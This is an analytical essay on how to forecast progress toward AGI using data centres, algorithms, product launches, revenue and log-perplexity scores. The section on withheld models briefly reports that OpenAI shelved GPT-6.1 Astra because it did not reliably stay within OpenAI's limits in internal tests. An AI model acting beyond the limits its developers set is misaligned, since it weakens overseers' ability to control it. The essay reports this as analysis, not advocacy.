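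OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training to GPT-4.5 and had both advantages, but Epoch AI thinks the company ran short of time. A larger model takes longer to attempt each practice task, so every experiment is slower and more expensive. OpenAI also had too few high-quality tasks, and Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

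Someone watching data centres would have correctly concluded that OpenAI's total use of compute was growing. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of the company's projections, that its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. But they would have been wrong to assume that more chips meant a bigger final training run, or that the biggest run would produce the best model.

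GPT-4.5 performed about as well as expected from its compute. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models of different sizes and found that GPT-4.5 was on or slightly above it. But GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, against $5 and $15 for GPT-4o, and Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed that OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. OpenAI soon withdrew it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the episode to show that models can improve in line with scaling laws without a proportionate gain in economic value.

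Reasoning training could bring gains for little extra compute only while it was a small share of the budget. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase it tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that started at 1% of the pretraining budget would equal that budget after eight months, and tripling it would then take as much additional compute as tripling pretraining. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

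That prediction looks good so far. According to *GPT 6* on the site LifeArchitect, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said in March 2026 that the company was training a model at Abilene that he thought would be the best in the world. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of research and large investments in pretraining as well as reinforcement learning. *My picture of the present in AI*, on the forum LessWrong, roughly estimates that Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model codenamed Spud each took about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, which is what GPT-5 would have taken on the old trend. The move to smaller training runs seems to have lasted only a year or two, but anyone forecasting from data centres would have been wrong about the leading models throughout that time.

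### The arrival of reasoning models

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. Developers train such a model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as competition maths questions. A program checks only the final answer, so nobody has to write out the steps of a solution. After many rounds of training, the model begins to check its own steps and abandon approaches that aren't working.

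The developer can also let the finished model write for longer before it answers. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more thinking time. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, later published cleaner evidence that the training method was responsible. It took an existing model and applied only this kind of reinforcement learning, with no human examples of reasoning. The model's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, with no change in its pretraining or number of parameters.

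In the summer of 2024, a forecaster who knew about every data centre in the world would have expected the next big improvement in 2025, because the first site with 100,000 H100s was only just opening and a large training run there would take months. Frontier models had even been getting smaller. According to Erdil (2024, *Frontier language models have become much smaller*), they had grown from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, then shrunk by about a factor of ten.

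The best scores on the ECI began to rise faster in late 2024, even though news from inside the laboratories seemed to support a slowdown. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor describe three press reports in quick succession at that time that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. Pretraining had disappointed people, but another way of using chips was beginning to work.

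Companies that already owned many chips could quickly start training reasoning models, so their data centres proved valuable. But they had ordered many of those chips before anyone had shown that this training would work so well.

### DeepSeek's small budget

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. American export rules kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, so DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. xAI's Colossus 1 had about fifty times as many chips. Someone judging by data centres would have put DeepSeek far behind the leaders.

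DeepSeek's V3 came close to GPT-4o on many standard tests. R1 came out only four months after OpenAI previewed o1 and scored 79.8% on the AIME, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1.

Much of the saving came from the design. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, in an arrangement known as a mixture of experts. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six operations per active parameter per token gives

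6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is about a sixth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, a clearly weaker model from 21 months earlier. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, so it got more out of each chip.

The widely reported cost of training DeepSeek's V3 was about $5.6 million. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covers the final training run, including a small amount of post-training. DeepSeek says in its technical report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had spent well over $1 billion on servers.

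Many accounts, including an article from MIT Sloan, give R1's cost as about $6 million. DeepSeek later said the additional training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000. Neither figure is the cost of starting a company and producing R1 from scratch.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. DeepSeek's final training run therefore cost several times less. The saving looks hundredfold only if you compare DeepSeek's final run with another company's entire budget, which is not a fair comparison.

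Some investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. *DeepSeek-R1*, a post on the mathematician John D. Cook's blog, gives a good reason to doubt that conclusion. In the Exascale Computing Project, an American supercomputing programme, better software made some scientific programs as much as 60 times faster, on top of the gains from hardware. The scientists used the extra speed to run much larger problems. AI developers did much the same, and demand for chips kept growing. DeepSeek shows that counting chips can be a very poor way to judge who is near the frontier, but it gives little reason to think that chips had stopped mattering.

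### Whether scaling current methods will be enough

All this is compatible with current methods reaching AGI if developers keep improving and enlarging them. Sara Hooker and Yann LeCun make the stronger claim that larger versions of current systems won't reach AGI.

Hooker's essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. She credits techniques that add little training compute, such as training a small model on a larger model's output. She also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, and calls the results for actual tasks "murky or inconsistent" (quoted in Dubach, 2026, *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*).

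Her examples are weaker than they look because parameter count doesn't measure compute. Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B, but Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. Falcon therefore took only about five times as much compute. By the same calculation, Llama-3 8B took nearly twice as much compute as BLOOM. A small model trained on an enormous amount of text is still a product of scale. Even so, Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon with about a fifth of the compute, which is a real gain from better data and methods.

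A second reply is that the best algorithms may need scale to show their value. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of language model, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, so a researcher with very little compute might have seen little reason to switch. Many later refinements saved about the same proportion of compute at every size.

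History supports this reply too. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie retells the roboticist Hans Moravec's account of AI between about 1960 and 1990, when a typical researcher's computer hardly got faster. Ideas that had seemed fruitless began to work once the machines improved. In 2021 Albanie, who worked in computer vision, saw a simple system with far more pretraining beat one he had carefully designed.

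Hooker has started a company, Adaption Labs, based on her view. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, reports that it is trying to build models that keep learning in use without expensive retraining. She told Kahn that most laboratories would not quadruple the size of their models each year, because the current architecture is saturating. The larger runs of 2026 are evidence against the idea that scaling has already ended, but she could still be right about continual learning.

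LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found his own company. He argues that a model that writes one token at a time will accumulate errors. If each token has an independent probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens has a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of staying correct. If e is 0.1%, that chance is 37% for a 1,000-token answer and about 1 in 22,000 for a 10,000-token answer.

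Reasoning models are the best evidence against this argument. They often write tens of thousands of tokens, and they do better on hard problems when they write more. The formula treats mistakes as permanent, but a model can detect a wrong step and go back. LeCun's argument is less convincing now than when he made it, at least for problems where training can reward a correct answer.

LeCun's argument about the physical world has held up better. He calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in around 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. With this kind of experience behind them, a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. He concludes that AI needs to learn how the world works from video and similar data, by predicting the data's important features rather than every word or pixel.

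Defenders of current methods point out that developers already train their models on images and video, and that a transformer can learn from any data they can turn into tokens. That is a fair reply, but success at mathematics and coding is weak evidence that these methods will be enough to build a robot plumber. LeCun's objection therefore matters much more if AGI has to do 95% of all economic activity than if it only has to replace remote workers. His alternative would probably need large data centres as well, since video takes far more computing power to process than text.

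### Secrecy and what outsiders can watch

The main objection to watching algorithms is that outsiders mostly can't see them. OpenAI published o1's scores but few details of how it trained the model. A method can be the main cause of progress and still be a poor indicator if nobody outside the company learns of it until the product comes out. Some knowledge about training isn't even written down. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay by someone who trains models, tries to express tacit knowledge and acknowledges that practitioners often know what works without a good theory of why.

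Research papers are the obvious place to look, since every innovation in Barnett's catalogue appeared in one. DeepSeek had developed only 5 of the 17 he listed for V3, and an outsider could have read about the other 12 before V3 existed. Knowing which papers will matter is much harder. In May 2023, 16 months before o1, OpenAI published work on rewarding correct steps in mathematical reasoning, but it was one of thousands of papers, and most new techniques stop working at a larger scale.

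Hiring gives some indication of which algorithms to watch. In July 2023 Noam Brown, who had built poker and Diplomacy programs that planned before they moved, announced that he had joined OpenAI to make those methods general. He suggested that it might be worth spending 1,000 times more on an answer. His announcement was an excellent clue to reasoning models, 14 months before they appeared. More recently, Kahn reports that Jerry Tworek left OpenAI to work on continual learning and that David Silver left Google DeepMind to build a company around reinforcement learning. These moves show where able people expect progress, but not whether their approaches will work, and founders raising money have a reason to sound confident.

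Public interviews have similar limits. Jakub Pachocki discussed extending reinforcement learning to longer tasks whose results are harder to check in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, a conversation The Transcript Desk transcribed in 2026. A forecaster can learn from it what OpenAI is attempting, but not how well it works.

The price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed level of performance gives evidence of methods already in use. Stanford's AI Index found that the price of matching GPT-3.5 on a general-knowledge test fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Chips didn't improve nearly that much in two years, so smaller models and better methods probably account for most of the fall. Lower profit margins can also reduce prices, so a single price cut is hard to interpret.

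A model's launch price can also be a clue to its size. GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens, a sixtieth of GPT-4.5's price, so anyone could guess on launch day that OpenAI had not simply built a bigger GPT-4.5.

Outsiders can learn the most about algorithms from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They can count the parameters, run their own tests and often read a detailed report on the training. Within months of o1, the release of R1 gave the public a working method for training models to reason. The lag between closed and open-weight models varies by subject, but in October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

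A delay of that length does little harm to a forecast several years ahead. A forecaster who read DeepSeek's report in January 2025 learned, seven months before GPT-5 came out, that reinforcement learning could transform an existing model at a small fraction of its original cost. But OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models worked. Open-weight releases help forecasters understand a breakthrough soon after it happens, but so far they have seldom helped them predict one.

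## The case for watching products and their use

A laboratory can't sell a model without letting customers try it, even if it keeps the training method secret. Forecasters who watch products therefore treat a release as the best public evidence of what AI can do. They draw on three kinds of evidence worth distinguishing: the launch itself, independent tests of the released model, and continued paid use.

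When a company launches a product, it chooses which claims to make about it. OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is an extreme case. Franzen (2026), in *Welcome to the AGI era*, reports that OpenAI described the model as the likely onset of AGI, and that its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words in the title. A company can say this about any model, so such claims are very weak evidence.

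Independent tests are more informative than a company's own launch claims. OpenAI's launch page gave Astra 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The same day, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two scores for the model. Astra got 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory, but 62.7% with the standard software ARC Prize uses to compare companies. Both scores were far above the roughly 0.5% that the best model managed in March, but anyone who read only the launch page would have missed the lower one and thought the model had almost no room to improve.

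Paid use tests a model on work that no benchmark contains. A law firm's documents are messy, its instructions are vague, and a partner has to sign the result. If the firm still pays after six months, its lawyers have judged thousands of answers and found them worth the money. Use also affects later models, because revenue pays for chips and records of what customers attempt reveal where the model fails and which skills would sell.

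### What the releases of November 2026 disclosed

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026. TecAdmin (2026), a site for developers, collected the terms from the companies' pages.

| Model | Released | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | $8 / $40 | Public |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | $8 / $40 | Verified organisations |
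| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | $2 / $10, doubling on 1 December | Public |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 12 November | $1.50 / $7.50 | Public, with a free tier |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | $8 / $40 | Public |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | $3 / $15 | Public |

Prices and access terms are reliable because customers would notice a false one immediately, but they need careful reading because some are temporary. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon cost a quarter as much as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, but its price was due to rise to half of theirs on 1 December.

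Large developers also publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on training data, internal use, biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up the development of new AI). According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public OpenAI model with a "high" rating for self-improvement. That rating probably matters more to a forecast of AGI than anything else in the launch. However, OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and gave the rating itself.

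Most of the performance figures also came from the sellers. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, at about 5% of the cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model.

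Astra's 5.5-point lead is much less exact than it looks, because including the nine tasks left out of Fable's average could change it a lot. If Fable averaged 50% on its 113 tasks, full marks on the other nine would raise its average to 53.7% and cut Astra's lead to 1.8 points, while nine zeros would lower it to 46.3% and widen the lead to 9.2 points. Astra would probably stay ahead in either case.

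The cost comparison is weaker. Both models have the same list prices for input and output tokens, so most of the twentyfold difference must come from the number used. OpenAI compared Fable at its maximum reasoning setting with Astra at "xhigh", one step below its own maximum. Fable might have scored nearly as well for much less money at a lower setting. The result is decent evidence that Astra is efficient, but it doesn't show that Fable needs twenty times the budget for the same work.

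Results that a company publishes against its own interest are easier to believe. For example, Anthropic published a table showing Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of its own Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench, by 53.9% to 51.4%.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also lists results from pre-release testing. The models took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, and they helped Anthropic's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Mathematicians can verify the formal proof if they have the file, but the migrations involve private code, so nobody outside Anthropic can verify them.

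Customers soon form their own opinions. thezvi recommended Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, but judged that for most purposes it would not be appreciably better than Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5. If models already do ordinary tasks well, ordinary users won't notice even large improvements, so their casual impressions are a limited guide to progress.

### How launches do on the five tests

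A product launch shows a model's ability only after a delay. Anthropic appears to have finished the model behind Fable 5.2 two or three months before selling it. TecAdmin lists a knowledge cutoff of 18 May for GPT-6.2 Astra, so its training ended at most six months before its release. A launch is an early sign only of what follows it, such as sales or changes in how people work.

Launch dates don't track ability closely either. The three companies that released products between 9 and 18 November probably did so because they timed their launches around one another's, rather than because all three had just made breakthroughs. Names are also a poor guide to ability, since a new version number can mean a new kind of training, as with o1, or mainly a cheaper and slightly better model.

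Launches are most useful as an indicator because they give the public access: outsiders can run their own tests on a model as soon as they can buy it. But that access doesn't last. OpenAI planned to shut down GPT-5 and o3 for developers on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after GPT-5 came out. GPT-5 is one of the two models that set the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). After the shutdown, researchers won't be able to run it on new benchmarks through OpenAI's service.

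A working product is harder to fake than a slogan, because every customer's request uses chips and a bad model soon gets a bad reputation. Launches are not very specific evidence of progress toward AGI, though. The GPT-6.2 announcement combined higher scores with lower prices, better formatting and less padding. Independent testing can separate the gain in ability from the other changes, so it deserves more weight than the launch that made it possible.

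### Models that companies hold back

Products are a good guide to ability only if companies release their best models. In 2026 they often held them back.

In the spring, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. METR estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, compared with about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which anybody could buy. The public got a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, in June. Releases can also be reversed. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic had pulled earlier Fable and Mythos models because of government directives.

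OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that the company had shelved it because the model didn't reliably stay within OpenAI's limits in internal tests. The problem was the model's behaviour, not a lack of ability. Anyone who tracked only launches would have seen no new Astra model between 3 September and 17 November, although OpenAI had already built one. If stronger models are harder to control, launches could become rarer while progress speeds up.

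On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians can confirm those results without access to the model. They can't find out how many problems it failed to solve, how much compute each proof took, or whether it is equally good at anything else. The manuscripts show that the model had this ability, but outsiders can't use them to score it against other models.

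When developers hold models back, public models always make the best existing ability look lower than it is. The effect on the trend depends on whether the delay is changing. If the best internal model is always three months ahead of the best public one, and scores rise by 14 ECI points a year, public scores are 3.5 points below internal ones but rise at the same rate.

Suppose the delay grows from two months to six over a year. Public models then show only eight months of progress in twelve, or 9.3 points instead of 14. A forecaster would mistake the longer delay for slower progress, so anyone who uses releases to measure the pace of progress also needs an up-to-date estimate of the delay.

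### Revenue and who vouches for it

Paid use leaves a financial record. Companies and journalists usually quote the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. It is more current than annual revenue, but Newsquawk's *Anthropic revenue run rate surpasses USD 65bln ahead of IPO* warns that it extrapolates from a short period and can overstate a company's revenue if that period was unusually strong.

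| Company and date | Run rate | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6 billion | OpenAI's finance chief |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Over $20 billion | OpenAI's finance chief |
| OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | Over $40 billion | Press reports |
| OpenAI, late September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources, through Axios |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | $9 billion | Analyst's note |
| Anthropic, late May 2026 | $47 billion | Analyst's note and press reports |
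| Anthropic, mid-August 2026 | Over $65 billion | Unnamed source, through Reuters |
| Anthropic, 30 September 2026 | About $71 billion | Anthropic's listing documents |
| Anthropic, end of October 2026 | About $81 billion | Anthropic's listing documents |

The analyst's note is Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The last two figures, from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, are the most trustworthy in the table because investors can sue a company that gives false figures when it lists its shares.

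Those documents also provide a check on Anthropic's earlier numbers. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives revenue of $11.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion for the third. Multiplied by four, these come to $46 billion and $68 billion a year. The run rates reported near the middle of each quarter were $47 billion and just over $65 billion, so the early reports were about right.

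Nobody can do the same for OpenAI, which hasn't published comparable accounts. Its reported run rate rose from "over $40 billion" to nearly $70 billion in less than seven weeks. It may have grown that fast, or the two reports may have counted different things.

Anthropic's customers were using its models much more heavily. Financial Express reports that the number spending at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in twelve months. Net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. Total revenue grew about thirteenfold over the same period, so if the retention and revenue figures cover the same kinds of customer, roughly 70% of current revenue comes from customers Anthropic already had a year ago. The ninefold increase in existing customers' spending suggests that the models work for them.

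This money now pays for most of the work on new models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts Anthropic's operating expenses at $17.5 billion, so revenue covered about 97% of them. If customers stopped paying, Anthropic would have to rely on investors or spend much less on research. A forecaster can therefore use current revenue as an early sign of future compute.

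Revenue is a poorer guide to one company's technical progress. Anthropic's revenue growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. According to the filing, price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by roughly $600 million between the quarters. Without them, growth would still have been only 52%.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) offers a better explanation in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He argues that Anthropic did poorly for a while relative to its competitors because people disliked several of its Opus models and GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions a possible summer lull and worries about how Fable handles customers' data.

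If he is right, Anthropic's growth slowed partly because a competitor's model had improved. A company's revenue depends on how good its models are compared with the alternatives, so progress across the industry can lower the revenue of a company that falls behind. Adding up several companies' revenue removes most of this problem.

Some customers also buy AI to copy it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) says these customers probably include other laboratories that train their models on Claude's answers. At that share, the first nine months' revenue of $33.2 billion would include about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion from such customers. Any of this that came from rival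 laboratories was spending on training data.

### Revenue as an anchor for forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses revenue as an anchor for its forecasts. It matches a level of AI ability to an amount of revenue, then extrapolates at about a tenfold increase in revenue for every 15 ECI points.

The figures above allow a rough check. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of about $29 billion at the end of 2025 and $141 billion at the end of September 2026, a 4.9-fold increase. The ratio implies a gain of

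15 × log₁₀(4.9) ≈ 10.3 points.

At 14 points a year, the gain over nine months should be 10.5 points. The gain implied by the run rates is very close to that, but half of the September total comes from Axios's unnamed sources. If OpenAI's run rate was $45 billion, the implied gain falls to 9 points.

If the two companies' combined run rate grows tenfold for every 15-point rise in the record ECI score, it would go from $141 billion to $1.4 trillion as the record rises from 166 to about 181. At 14 points a year, that would take about 13 months, until around the end of October 2027.

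The forecaster then has to guess how much revenue AGI would bring in. Mint puts world output last year at $118 trillion. If AGI would bring in 10% of that, the combined run rate would have to rise 84-fold, which corresponds to 29 points and a date in autumn 2028. If it would bring in 1%, the date moves to autumn 2027. An advantage of the method is that a tenfold error in the guess changes the date by only about a year.

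The trend can't continue for long, however. Three tenfold steps would take the run rate to $141 trillion around the end of 2029, more than the world produced last year. Before then, either revenue must grow more slowly for each ECI point or the world economy must grow extraordinarily fast. A forecaster who expects AGI by 2030 may accept the second, but the revenue data can't show that it will happen.

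Compute may limit revenue even sooner. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure and had $17 billion in revenue. According to NDTV Profit, its spending commitments for the following twelve months were $70.7 billion. At the same ratio of compute to revenue, that would support about $120 billion in revenue, roughly half of the approximately $250 billion it would need over those months to stay on the tenfold path. Anthropic could buy more compute at short notice, as it did at high prices in the third quarter, or earn more revenue from each chip. But anyone who expects the next tenfold increase to arrive on schedule should explain where the chips will come from.

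The anchor is also much too noisy for short periods. Applied to Anthropic alone, it would imply a gain of 5.8 ECI points from the second quarter's growth and only 2.5 from the third quarter's, but the record ECI score rose by about four points between June and September. Revenue is best used over a year or more and for the whole industry.

### Slow firms or limited models

Sales to enthusiastic customers can grow quickly while most firms barely change. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew several times over in a similar period. The simplest explanation for the difference is that existing users were doing much more with AI. A survey that asks firms whether they use AI counts a bakery that drafts its adverts with a chatbot the same as a software company that uses one for most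 of its programming.

Researchers studying coding have tried to measure what people produce. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. Their result supports two different conclusions.

One is that the models are very capable and organisations are slow. Programmers still have to agree on what to build, review the code, test it and get permission to ship it. Suppose writing code makes up 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. The total work falls to

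0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 ≈ 0.77

of what it was, which allows 30% more releases. An enormous improvement in coding would then produce exactly the modest gain that the researchers found. There is a good precedent too. The economic historian Paul David showed that American factories took about four decades to get large productivity gains from electricity, because they first had to redesign their buildings and methods around it.

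The other conclusion is that the remaining work shows what the models can't do. An AGI could review the code, run the tests and work out what customers want. If people still have to do those jobs, AI lacks some abilities that AGI requires and that a coding benchmark didn't measure. Someone who defines AGI as a system that can replace most workers can't dismiss the other 64% of the work as just a bottleneck.

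Both readings are probably partly right, and downloads are weak evidence for choosing between them. People have only so much time for new apps, so downloads might stay flat even if every app improved. Code volume can instead overstate progress, because it can rise much faster than useful output. Mint reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR estimated that the improvement of Anthropic's models had sped up by a factor of only 1.9. The two figures cover different periods, but that can't explain such a large gap.

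The timing of productivity gains would be better evidence of whether the main obstacle is slow organisations or limited AI ability. If it is slow organisations, a firm that keeps using the same model should become steadily more productive as it rearranges its work, and new firms designed around AI should do much better than old ones. If it is limited ability, reorganisation should help only a little, and output should jump when a stronger model arrives. Researchers could test this by following the same firms through several model releases. The survey's overall adoption rate can't show which obstacle matters more, because the survey doesn't record which models firms use or how much work they give them.

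## The case for measuring the models directly

Data centres and sales are indirect measures of how capable AI models are, which is what a forecaster of AGI wants to know. Chips can spend years running old models, and a company's sales can fall because a competitor has improved. People who hold the fourth view would rather measure the models' capabilities directly. They would do this as soon as training ends, without waiting for the product to go on sale, and would use the same test every year if possible.

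Developers have long had such a measure but mostly kept the results private. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed log-perplexity scores for the company's models since GPT-3.5, which measure how well each model predicted a fixed body of computer code. Pachocki argued that surprising new abilities come mainly from improvements in log-perplexity, and that developers should agree on levels they won't pass until they can monitor their models better. He acknowledged that the scores would show competitors where OpenAI stands.

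### How the score works

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Log-perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of n tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n,

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second after seeing the first, and so on. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like", and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate".

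If a model gives the tokens of a two-token text probabilities of 50% and 20%, its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.61) / 2, or 1.15. A better model that gives them 60% and 40% scores 0.71. Lower is better, and a model that gave every token in the text a probability of 100% would score 0.

This is the same as the loss in a scaling law, so a developer can forecast it for a planned training run. But scores on different texts aren't comparable. The scaling law gives DeepMind's Chinchilla model a loss of 1.94 on ordinary text, while OpenAI's models score below 1 on code, partly because it is more repetitive and easier to predict.

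The score also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. In the example, the first model gave the whole text a probability of 50% × 20%, or 10%. If a different tokenizer had cut the same text into three tokens and the model had still given the whole text a probability of 10%, its log-perplexity would have been 0.77 instead of 1.15, even though it was no better at predicting the text.

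### OpenAI's 13 models

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test data as a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI kept out of training. OpenAI chose this data because it relies most on the resulting scores to judge its own pretraining. The published results cover 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model. OpenAI tested each as a base model, before post-training.

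Pachocki linked some of the scores to abilities. The middle column below shows the probability a model would need to assign to each correct token to reach each score.

| Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability per token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
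| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | Not yet known |

A model writes thousands of tokens in a long proof, so small gains at each step can add up. An improvement from 40% to 47% may help explain the much larger difference between GPT-4 and a system that solves open problems in mathematics.

The table describes what happened after each model existed, and nobody could have written the last column in advance. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky making this complaint about the whole scale. Pachocki agrees that the thresholds weren't predictable. He expects transformative new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be. A forecaster who knew every model's exact score until 2030 would still have to guess which one was an AGI.

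It is also unclear how much of each ability came from the base model. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year, and the breakthrough came when it switched to the base model that scored 0.76, which is decent evidence that the better base helped. But reasoning training had also improved a lot since GPT-4, so a base model with the same score might have solved very few of these problems in 2023.

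OpenAI lists four weaknesses of its own measure. Companies use different test and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Predicting tokens isn't a task anyone needs done. The score doesn't capture improvements outside pretraining, especially reasoning. And nobody knows the lowest achievable score, which must be above zero because even a programmer's closest colleague can't guess every line she will write.

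The unknown floor makes it hard to say how big an improvement is. Suppose that each tenfold increase in effective compute removes 30% of the loss above the floor, roughly as in DeepMind's scaling law for text. If the floor is 0.3, improving from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 6 times as much effective compute. If the floor is 0.5, it takes about 19 times as much, and if the floor is 0.6, about 70 times. The rate for code may differ, but the size of the improvement would still depend heavily on the floor.

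### Nearly three flat years

Two days after OpenAI's post, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fits two straight lines to the scores by release date, leaving out the internal model. The first line falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022. The second begins in February 2026 and falls by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

Even the slow line overstates progress for most of the period it covers. At 0.022 a year, the total fall before the break is at most about 0.09, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 accounts for 0.08 of that. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, although it came out almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, which scored about the same as GPT-5.5, a model OpenAI released more than a year later.

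During those years, worldwide sales of AI computing power grew 2.5-fold a year and xAI opened a site with 100,000 H100s, but OpenAI's base models hardly improved at predicting code. There are three possible explanations, and they have different implications for how well infrastructure indicates progress toward AGI.

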